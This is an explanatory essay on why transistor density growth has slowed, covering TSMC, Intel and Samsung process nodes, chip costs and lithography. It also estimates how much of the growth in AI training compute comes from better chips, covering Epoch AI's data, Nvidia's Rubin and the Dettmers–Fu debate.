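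In 2021 this record was a good reason to distrust anyone announcing the end of Moore's law. Such predictions were common enough that the industry joked about them. Density had grown about 300-fold since the warnings of around 2000, even though some of the problems behind those warnings were real. But clock speed had also risen steadily until Dennard scaling ended, which showed that a long trend could stop.

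### A 35% gain in five years

By late 2025 the densest chips on sale, which TSMC made at its 3-nanometre nodes, had only about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than Apple's M1 had in 2020. At the old pace, density would have quadrupled in those five years.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the M1 was ahead of the trend when it came out. No 2-nanometre chips had reached the market yet, and density had often lagged just before a major new node. But the shortfall was a factor of three, and the 2-nanometre nodes are not nearly three times as dense as the nodes before them.

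The industry has also delayed its own targets. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems once projected a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres for 2028, but now projects it for 2033. The dimensions it projected in 2021 implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, whereas TSMC's plans for that year come to less than 400 million, even in the most tightly packed logic. The roadmap attributes the delay partly to designers finding other ways to fit more into a given area, which gives manufacturers less need to bring the wires closer together. By that explanation, the delay doesn't prove that anyone has reached a physical limit, but density has still fallen behind the roadmap's earlier projections.

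### The 2-nanometre nodes and A14

Three companies now make chips with processes they call 2-nanometre or equivalent. *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*, by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, lists TSMC's N2 as in high-volume production and Intel's 18A as in manufacture. It reports that 50–60% of the chips made with Samsung's SF2 work. The first products were for phones and laptops rather than AI data centres.

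Published densities for these nodes vary a lot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives TechInsights' density estimates for the most compact logic cells, the small standard circuits that designers combine into a processor. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) cites lower figures.

| Node | Logic density, TechInsights (million per mm²) | Logic density, TrendForce (million per mm²) |
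|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 313 | 236 |
| Intel 18A | 238 | 184 |
| Samsung SF2 | 231 | not given |

The two figures for N2 differ by a third. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that the result depends heavily on the mix of circuits the analyst assumes. Both sets of figures put TSMC well ahead of Intel, so they are useful for ranking companies at one moment. But combining an early node from one set with a later node from the other could produce almost any trend.

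TSMC's next full step is A14, which TSMC (2025) announced with more than 20% higher logic density than N2 and production in 2028. The company has kept to that date. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that trial manufacturing, known as risk production, will start in 2027. In November 2026 TSMC released a nearly final kit of design rules. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, takes this as a sign that customers can start designing products. According to TSMC's paper for a December 2026 engineering conference, summarised by 권 (2026) in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*, A14 offers about 20% more chip density than N2, and either 10–15% more speed at the same power or 25–30% less power at the same speed.

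N2 entered volume production in late 2025, so the step to A14 takes about three years. If density grows by a factor of 1.2 in three years, then

doubling time = 3 × ln 2 / ln 1.2 = 3 × 0.693 / 0.182 ≈ 11.4 years

At the old pace, density would have multiplied by 2.3 in three years. The estimated doubling time changes little under other reasonable assumptions. If A14 arrives early in 2028, after two and a half years, the doubling time is 9.5 years. TSMC (2026) plans to follow A14 in 2029 with A13, which reduces area by a further 6%. Density would then increase by a factor of about 1.27 in the four years from N2 to A13, and the doubling time would again be between 11 and 12 years.

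TSMC has a separate line of nodes for AI chips, but the first, A16, offers an even smaller gain in density. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) describes A16 as 8–10% denser than N2P, an improved version of N2, with mass production due in the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC has since said that A16 will be ready in 2026 but that volume production will begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). A16's successor, A12, is due in 2029, and TSMC has published no density figure for it.

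A competitor could in principle move faster, and Samsung once planned to. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* listed Samsung's 1.4-nanometre node for 2027, a year before A14. Samsung now aims for 2029, according to 권.

### Why logic gets denser faster than whole chips

Scotten Jones (2021) recorded in *Logic Leadership in the PPAC era* that TSMC promised 70% more density when it moved from 5 nanometres to 3. Yet the densest 3-nanometre chips were only 35% denser than Apple's M1, a 5-nanometre chip. Both numbers can be right because the 70% applied to logic, the circuits that calculate, while a processor also contains memory and analog circuits.

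The memory on a processor is mostly SRAM, which typically uses six transistors to store each bit and keeps data beside the circuits that use it. Analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as those that connect the chip to the outside world, shrink least. TSMC's "chip density" is based on a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog. If those are shares of the area, making logic 1.7 times as dense without shrinking anything else would reduce the chip's area to 0.5 / 1.7 + 0.5 = 0.79 of the original, so the chip would be only 1.26 times as dense. The actual gain of 35% suggests that the SRAM and analog half shrank a little too.

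SRAM has been the main disappointment. At N2 and 18A it reaches about 38 megabits per square millimetre, a little under 20% more than before. The memory cells themselves have improved less than the density figures suggest. At TSMC's 7-nanometre node, which went into production in 2018, a cell covered 0.027 square micrometres, so a square millimetre of nothing but cells would have held 37 megabits. Real arrays held 25, according to SemiWiki, because the circuits that read and write the cells also need space. N2's cells cover 0.021 square micrometres, equivalent to 48 megabits per square millimetre, and real arrays hold 38. The cell has therefore shrunk by only 22% in more than seven years. The rest of the density gain came from reducing the space used by the read and write circuits from about a third of the array to a fifth, which leaves less to cut.

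A14 should do better. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* reports a target below 0.017 square micrometres per SRAM cell, at least 19% less than at N2. About 1.24 times as many cells would then fit into the same area, matching the 1.23-fold gain that TSMC expects for logic. If the analog parts don't change, the chip's area falls to 0.85 of its N2 size, a density gain of 1.18, which is close to TSMC's own figure of 1.2. SRAM therefore no longer limits A14's density gain, but logic density itself now improves by less than a quarter in a full generation, whereas older nodes doubled it.

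Density growth slowed much earlier in DRAM, the main memory that HBM stacks are made of. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, which needs a certain surface area to hold enough charge to be read reliably. Manufacturers could not shrink that surface, so they made the capacitors taller and thinner. Density followed a clear exponential until about 2010 and has since doubled roughly once a decade.

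### Did transistors stop getting cheaper in 2011?

Density growth could slow without hurting buyers much if each transistor kept getting cheaper. Many people in the industry believe that this fall in cost ended with the 28-nanometre node. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Sarah Constantin dates the end to 2011 and, citing the consultancy International Business Strategies, says that costs have since risen to "$2.16" at 3 nanometres.

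The $2.16 has no unit, and it can't be the price of one transistor, since a phone processor with 20 billion of them would then cost $43 billion. Analysts normally quote the cost of a billion transistors or of 100 million gates, where a gate is a simple logic circuit of about four transistors. A billion transistors would cost about $5.40 if the $2.16 is for 100 million gates, but only $2.16 if it is already for a billion transistors. A reader who combines two charts with different units could easily mistake a fall in cost for a rise.

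IBS has also changed its forecasts. In 2012 it projected that gates would cost more at the 20-nanometre and 16/14-nanometre nodes than at earlier nodes. In *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, its head, Handel Jones (2015), expected large benefits from moving to 10 nanometres. *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Or-Bach, 2016) reproduced an IBS table in which the cost rose with every generation.

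Manufacturers disagreed with each other too. According to the same article, Samsung showed a slide saying that 28 nanometres would have the lowest cost per transistor of any node. Intel's Vivek Singh had presented a chart in which the cost kept falling along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and slightly faster at 14 and 10 nanometres. In *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, Or-Bach (2015) responds to the chart by asking whom to believe. Intel was trying to attract customers to its factories at the time, and Or-Bach was selling an alternative to shrinking transistors.

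Wafer prices are a better guide, because they are what customers pay. According to figures from the research firm IC Insights, reported by EEJournal (2018), the price of a wafer slightly more than doubled between 28 and 20 nanometres. Apple's phone chips became about 2.3 times as dense at that step, from 9.8 million transistors per square millimetre in the A7 to 22.5 million in the A8. The two changes nearly cancel, so cost per transistor did stall at 20 nanometres, at least for a while.

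Over a longer period it seems to have fallen. TechSpot relays estimates by Bajarin, whose cost model for AI chips has the cost doubling between N5 and A16. He puts Apple's wafers at $5,000 for the A7 in 2013 and $18,000 for the A18 Pro in 2024, or $0.07 and $0.25 per square millimetre. Each chip measures a little over 100 square millimetres:

| Chip | Silicon cost per chip | Transistors | Cost per billion transistors |
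|---|---|---|---|
| A7 (28 nm) | about $7 | 1 billion | about $7 |
| A18 Pro (3 nm) | about $26 | 20 billion | about $1.30 |

This is a fall of about 80%, or 14% a year, which is still substantial but slower than the 20–30% a year that was normal while Moore's law held. The calculation leaves out defective chips, but even if every A7 had worked, more than four out of five A18 Pros would have to be defective to cancel the whole fall. The older wafer price is also uncertain, because TechSpot attributes the A7 to TSMC when Samsung made it.

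Other estimates show no fall in the cost of a transistor, partly because analysts choose different products and partly because they count costs differently. A defect ruins a whole chip, so the same number of defects wastes far more silicon on a wafer of very large AI chips than on a wafer of small phone chips. The cost model in SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020) assumes that every node gets a new factory producing 35,000 wafers a month, and it leaves out the cost of masks. Assuming new factories overstates the cost of each node for a company that can reuse old machines, while leaving out masks understates costs, especially at the newest nodes, where masks cost most. The tutorial *Cost of transistors*, which plots figures from the chip designer Marvell, adds that customers pay by the wafer, so the cost of a working transistor depends on the chip's size and how well it tolerates defects.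 Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* explains that the graph often cited for the stall, by Google's Milind Shah, shows costs relative to the 28-nanometre node, not actual prices.

The claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper for good in 2011 is therefore too strong. There is a better case that their cost is rising at the newest nodes. Bajarin finds that the cost per transistor stays flat or falls slightly until N3E, a later version of TSMC's 3-nanometre node, and rises after that. He estimates that factory capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16. At the last major transition, manufacturers could reuse 60–70% of their equipment. They can reuse much less now, because new transistors and new wiring need different machines. If a wafer costs far more to process and holds only 20% more transistors,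 each transistor costs more.

### Leakage, heat and the printing of small features

No single barrier limits how small transistors can get. One problem is that a transistor's gate has to stop the current when the switch is off, and shorter gates let more current through. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that heat would start randomly flipping silicon transistors once their gates were 4 to 5 nanometres long, and expects the industry to get there by about 2030. Process names such as "2 nanometres" make this limit look closer than it is. In N2, the gates repeat every 45 nanometres, according to TrendForce, and although each gate takes up only part of that distance, it is still well over 5 nanometres long. Other materials could allow shorter gates. Researchers at Tsinghua University have made a transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate from graphene and molybdenum disulphide, but making one in a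 laboratory is very different from making billions on every chip.

Heat limits how many of its transistors a chip can use at once. If each circuit on A14 uses 25–30% less power and 1.2 times as many fit in the same area, that area produces 10–16% less heat. If designers take the extra speed instead, each circuit uses as much power as before and the area produces 20% more heat. Much of the benefit of a new node now comes from lower power use, which transistor counts don't measure.

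Printing smaller features requires either a shorter wavelength or lenses that take in a wider cone of light. The smallest printable width is a factor times the wavelength, divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide that cone is. The factor is 0.61 in the general formula for lenses, but careful lighting and mask design reduce it to roughly 0.32. Today's EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so they can print features down to about 13 nanometres in a single exposure. The newer High-NA machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which lowers the limit to about 8 nanometres. Intel intends to use them for its 14A node in 2027 or 2028. TSMC plans to do without them through 2029, and its senior vice president Kevin Zhang called them "very, very expensive". X-rays have much shorter wavelengths, but they knock electrons loose in whatever they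 hit, which blurs the pattern. The smallest features anyone has printed with X-rays are about 30 nanometres wide, larger than the smallest that ultraviolet light can print.

### New transistors, new wiring and stacked chips

Manufacturers have changed the shape of the transistor twice to control leakage. In the original flat design, the gate lay on top of the channel that carries the current. From 2011, Intel and then others raised the channel into a fin so the gate could cover three sides of it. At N2, 18A and SF2, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This design, called gate-all-around, is in mass production.

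Another change, backside power delivery, moves a chip's power wires below the transistors so that they no longer compete for space with the signal wires above. This can make a circuit smaller without shrinking any of its parts. Intel already uses it in 18A, and TSMC will start with A16. Samsung has reported research results of 8% more speed or 15% less power. The effect on density varies with the design. TrendForce links 18A's low logic density to its backside wiring, while TSMC expects A16 to be denser than N2P. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, A14 will first appear without backside power delivery because it costs more and many phone and laptop chips gain little from it.

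A larger jump in density would have to come from stacking transistors. A chip needs two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other and could roughly double density, but it is still a laboratory device. The VLSI Symposium's 2026 programme included CFETs with gates 45 nanometres apart and described them as the most advanced so far, but that spacing is no tighter than N2's. CFETs are hard to manufacture because some steps need high temperatures that can damage metal already in place, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* describes. None of the nodes TSMC has announced through 2029 uses them.

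Companies also already sell processors made by stacking finished chips. TSMC plans to offer A14 chips stacked on other A14 chips in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections in a given area as its stacked N2 chips. Companies could in principle keep adding layers, but nobody has shown that a tall stack of processors would be practical to cool or cheap enough to make. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops, already has more than 100 layers of cells, but it gives off much less heat than a processor.

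| Method | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistors | In production at TSMC, Intel and Samsung |
| Backside power delivery | In production at Intel; volume production at TSMC due in 2027 |
| High-NA EUV | Intel plans to use it from 2027 or 2028; TSMC has no plans through 2029 |
| Stacked finished chips | In production; A14 on A14 due in 2029 |
| Stacked transistors (CFET) | Laboratory only |

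Package size is growing fastest. TSMC measures its packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages and plans 14-reticle ones for 2028, with room for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of HBM. That is two and a half times the area in two years, so the number of transistors in a package can keep doubling at Moore's pace for a while, even though density isn't doubling that fast. The added transistors come from using more silicon, which the buyer has to pay for.

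## How much of AI's computing growth comes from better transistors

On TSMC's current plans, transistor density will take about a decade to double. The computing used to train the largest AI models doubles about twice a year. Most of the difference comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, and much of the rest comes from chip designs that suit AI better. The computing in a training run is the product of four factors:

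training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Speed here means a chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Better transistors mainly affect speed per chip, which also depends on several other things.

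### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown. It used 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, excluding models fine-tuned from existing ones. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, and repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the result depended on which models were included.

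| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.43 | 33% |

Faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth. When factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all the logarithms, 1.29. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

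The three rates multiply to growth of 3.65 times a year, while Epoch's direct measurement of training compute shows 4.17 times. They differ because developers publish different details about different models, so each trend is based on a different subset of the 63 models. Rising utilisation may also explain a little of the growth. Epoch had utilisation figures for only 22 models, from which it estimated a rise of about 1.1 times a year, and it left utilisation out of the main analysis.

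If chips had stopped getting faster in 2018 and the other two factors had grown as before, training compute would have grown 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.59 times a year instead of 3.65. It would have doubled every 8.7 months instead of every 6.4, and grown about 120-fold over five years instead of about 650-fold. Growth of 2.59 times a year is still much faster than Moore's law ever was. Developers could probably also have made up part of the difference by buying more of the old chips with the same budget, since new chips usually cost more than the ones they replace.

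The 27% depends somewhat on the choice of data. When Epoch AI started the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Epoch AI also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2019. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Epoch's split of that growth into a factor of 1.6 from more chips and 1.6 from more performance per chip. Faster chips therefore account for half of the growth in supercomputer performance, which doesn't depend on training time.

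The computing used to train language models has grown still faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year. These figures imply that a dollar spent on training buys about 1.43 times as much computing each year, and that higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth. If faster chips contributed a factor of 1.41 a year here as well, computing would have grown about 3.5 times a year without them.

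### How long can a training run last?

Training time can't keep growing 50% a year, because a developer who starts a very long run is stuck with the methods and hardware available at the start. A rival who starts later with better ones can finish first.

A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a fixed date and has to choose the length of the run, *L*. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, starting earlier by *L* years means using technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−*gL*). The effective computing in the run is then proportional to

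*L* × e^(−*gL*)

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and hardware price-performance 1.35 times, so *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months, which is Epoch's median. Its confidence interval goes from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Since 2020, the training time of the leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, Epoch expects runs to reach the limit on training time around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers can then compensate by using more chips, either by building training clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites. If they don't, the annual growth factor in Epoch's decomposition falls from 3.65 to 2.38 (1.41 × 1.69), and faster chips supply 40% of the remaining growth. Growth in computing would therefore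 depend more on chip improvement while growth in transistor density is slowing.

If hardware price-performance stopped improving, developers would have less reason to wait, and the best length for a training run would rise slightly, to 1/ln 3 = 0.91 years, or 10.9 months. With run lengths growing 1.4 times a year, that higher limit would allow eight or nine more months of growth.

### Where the speed of a chip comes from

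Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the gains in speed per chip. He told a 2023 conference of chip engineers that the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at AI inference, the work of running a trained model, had risen 1,000-fold in ten years (Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia blog). *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023) charts the rise from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the series to the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip with a peak of 20,000 trillion.

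| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Chip area | not listed | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Shorter number formats helped most. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can use 8-bit ones and the B200 4-bit ones. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. The circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length, so cutting the length to a quarter lets a designer fit about 16 times as many multipliers in the same space.

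Complex instructions save energy because each one does more arithmetic, so the processor fetches and decodes fewer of them. By Dally's figures, one multiplication and addition of 16-bit numbers takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but fetching and decoding the instruction and its data takes about 30, or twenty times as much. Nvidia's matrix units, called Tensor Cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction, which cuts this overhead to between 16% and 22% of the energy used for the arithmetic.

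Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, so it doubles the speed only for models in which developers have set many parameters to zero. The chip area doubled because a B200 packages together two chips, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, with a fast connection between them.

Dally credits the manufacturing process with a factor of only 2.5, or 13% of the thousandfold gain on a logarithmic scale, although Nvidia moved from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre nodes in those ten years. This figure probably understates the effect of denser transistors. By Nvidia's specifications, the K20X has about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion on a chip about one and a half times as large, so density rose nearly eightfold. Many of the extra transistors went into the matrix units and the memory that feeds them, and Dally's table counts the resulting gain under complex instructions.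 A fair estimate of the contribution of better transistors is a factor of between 2.5 and 8.

A factor of 2.5 over ten years is 1.10 times a year, and a factor of 8 is 1.23 times a year. If the process kept improving at the same pace after 2018, these rates account for 7% and 16% of the growth in training compute, which Epoch puts at 3.65 times a year in total. TSMC plans a density gain of 1.2 times in three years for A14. At that pace, density would supply less than 5% of the growth, even if the whole density gain counted toward compute.

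Dally's thousandfold gain amounts to a doubling every year, whereas Epoch found that the speed of the chips developers trained on grew by a factor of only 1.41 a year. The figures differ partly because Dally counts the shortest number format each chip can use and adds the benefit of sparsity. Epoch used each chip's peak speed in the format the developer actually trained in. If the developer hadn't stated the format, Epoch assumed 16 bits where the chip supported it. Developers have been slower to adopt short formats for training than for inference because training is more sensitive to rounding errors.

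### How price-performance rises while density stalls

Developers have to pay for their chips, so performance per dollar matters as much as performance. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, after inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, which is faster than Moore's law.

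The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on the H100 and the closely related H200, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A trend fitted to three years of data with one jump is fragile, and using only the first and last quarters would give about 40% a year. But a longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times as much performance for the money, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years.

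Splitting price-performance into three terms shows how it can rise this fast when denser chips no longer bring much cheaper transistors:

performance per dollar = performance per transistor × transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost × manufacturing cost as a share of the price

Moore's law used to increase the number of transistors a dollar buys, but at the newest nodes that number has stalled or is falling, if Bajarin's cost model is right. Recent gains came mainly from better performance per transistor, through the number formats and matrix units that Dally describes. At the 75% gross margin Bajarin uses, a rise in the cost of silicon affects only a quarter of what the buyer pays.

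Lower profit margins could also make computing cheaper. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, its prices would fall from four times the manufacturing cost to twice, a one-time doubling of performance per dollar. Google and Amazon already avoid part of that margin by designing their own chips and paying a manufacturing partner to supply them. In Epoch's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Outside customers would pay more for the Google and Amazon chips, because Epoch counts what the two companies spend to obtain them, not what they charge to rent them out.

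Epoch measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations times the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same. But a chip designed to favour one short format can still score higher. According to Nvidia, the first Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, and Blackwell Ultra, the version in the GB300, does it three times as fast. This raises the chip's score by half, but only developers who can use 4-bit numbers benefit. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

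### Are the one-off gains nearly used up?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks AI hardware has almost finished improving. He is known for getting models to run with fewer bits per number, which was the largest source of past gains. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that all gains since then have come from features that can be added only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. His research found which short formats work best, and manufacturers have adopted them. He expects any further change to trade memory use against speed instead of improving both.

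His physical argument is about moving data from memory to the circuits that calculate. He thinks the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but help less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A company could easily build a chip with a peak of 10¹⁹ operations a second, he writes, but no memory could supply data fast enough to sustain that rate. He allows for some further gains from better HBM, packaging and the way companies connect chips in a rack, and expects the rack-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

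He argues that AI gets expensive to improve without better GPUs, because each equal step in a model's quality takes several times as much computing as the one before. Better hardware used to offset most of that increase, but now developers have to pay for it. He expected scaling to last one or two more years.

Taken literally, the claim about 2018 conflicts with Epoch's price data, in which the GB300 is 37 times better value than a chip from 2016. Dettmers would reply that the difference comes from the features on his list. A buyer has no reason to care whether a gain can be repeated, so the disagreement is about whether more such features will follow.

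Dally's figures support Dettmers here, although Dally is optimistic. Shortening numbers from 32 bits to 8 gave a factor of 16, or 4 for each halving, but going from 8 bits to 4 gave only 2. Designers can halve the length only twice more, and a one-bit number can't hold much information. Cutting instruction overhead once gave a factor of 12.5, but matrix units have reduced that overhead to around a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic, so removing the rest would make the chip only about 1.2 times as efficient. In 2024 Dally expected another factor of 10 in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Nvidia's chips had become 1,250 times as efficient in the previous 12 years, or about 10 times every four years. At that rate, they would achieve the gain he expected by about 2028.

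Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the physical constraints are real but thinks developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often use about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Developers had also barely begun to train with 4-bit numbers. The models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect the effect of newer clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

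Fu is probably right about the waste, but better utilisation is also a one-time gain. Raising it from 20% to 100%, which nobody could do in practice, would multiply training compute by five, or one year's growth at the current rate. Some of the waste also comes from the problem Dettmers describes, because chips that wait for data are idle however good the software is. Fu and Dettmers discussed this in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers again stressed the limits imposed by moving data and Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused.

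Inference has more room for improvement. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while the chips' peak computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of peak computing power therefore produced almost 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier, which fits Fu's view.

### What Nvidia's Rubin adds

Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, is the first big test of Dettmers's prediction. When Nvidia presented the chip in January, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported a fivefold gain in inference speed over Blackwell. That figure compares Rubin with sparsity to Blackwell without it. Nvidia's current specifications allow a fairer comparison. None of the speeds in the table count sparsity, and a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second.

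| Per GPU | Blackwell (GB200, 2024) | Rubin (2026) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6× |
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× |
| 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× |
| 4-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 10 | 35 | 3.5× |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4× |

At 16 bits, Rubin's speed rose only in proportion to its transistor count. At 8 and 4 bits, it rose more than twice as much, because Nvidia devoted more of the chip to short number formats. Dettmers thought gains of this kind were over, and this one was bigger than he allowed for. Such gains can't continue for long, because only so much of a chip's area can go to one format.

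For training, much of the benefit of lower precision is still to come. A developer who moves from 16-bit training on Blackwell to 4-bit training on Rubin raises the peak speed of each chip 14-fold. Nvidia has shown that 4-bit training can work by submitting the first such results to MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. If the largest training runs can make the same switch, the 14-fold gain would equal more than a year and a half of growth at 5 times a year.

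The measured training speedup is less than 3.5 times, partly because the latest results compare Rubin with Blackwell Ultra, which was already better at 4-bit arithmetic. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as Blackwell Ultra in November. Rubin also kept nearly all of its per-GPU speed in larger groups. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the time to train one large language model from 16 minutes to about four.

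Inference improved far more. On a test in which AI agents write code and do office work, a Rubin system produced about 410 tokens (pieces of text) a second per kilowatt, compared with about 37 for a GB300 system, when each user received at least 50 tokens a second. This 11-fold gain took about a year, and the newer chips had only 1.6 times as many transistors. At that response speed, the GB300 system handled 48 requests at once and the Rubin system 1,024. Most of the difference must come from faster memory, faster connections between chips and better software, because the chips' peak speed rose far less than 11-fold. Dettmers was right that moving data limits AI chips, but engineers still had a lot of room to improve data movement in 2026.

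Nvidia will find it harder to add chip area to its processors. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who keeps notes on supercomputer hardware, points out that Blackwell and Rubin both consist of two chips of the largest printable size, so Rubin gained no area over Blackwell. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* relays unconfirmed reports that Nvidia also planned a version with four such chips but cancelled it over technical problems.

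Rubin may still produce the next jump in price-performance. Epoch's series ends before Rubin systems began to ship in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia expected to sell about $20 billion of them that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. TSMC makes the chip at a 3-nanometre node, a step behind the leading edge, so Nvidia can count on at least one more gain in density from a process that already exists.

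## Why so few firms can make leading-edge chips

TSMC makes Rubin for Nvidia, and few other companies could. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel produce chips at 2-nanometre or equivalent nodes. Many more companies used to make leading-edge chips. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the economics of chip factories, reproduces a 2012 count by the engineer Luca Benini, who found 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometre node of the early 2000s but only five at 22 or 20 nanometres.

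Most of the companies that left still sell chips. AMD competed with Intel in manufacturing until it ran into financial trouble, which some accounts blame partly on the cost of a factory in Germany. In 2009 it spun off its fabs as a new company, GlobalFoundries. In 2017 GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Sanjay Jha, estimated that a fab for 7-nanometre chips would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and one for 5-nanometre chips $14 billion to $18 billion. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre node and kept to older ones, and AMD turned to TSMC for its most advanced processors.

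Every new node brings large fixed costs. Two of them, factories and research, have grown faster than most companies' sales.

### Rock's law

According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Moore discussed it publicly in the 1990s and, as the blog Conversable Economist (2025) recounts, credited it to Arthur Rock, an early Intel investor and board member.

By 2003 the law seemed to have failed. It implied that a fab should cost $5 billion by the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 article by Ross that gives VLSI Research's estimate of only $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Costs had stopped rising because the machines had become faster. They processed 40 to 50 wafers an hour, up from 20 in the early 1990s, so a factory could produce more without buying more machines.

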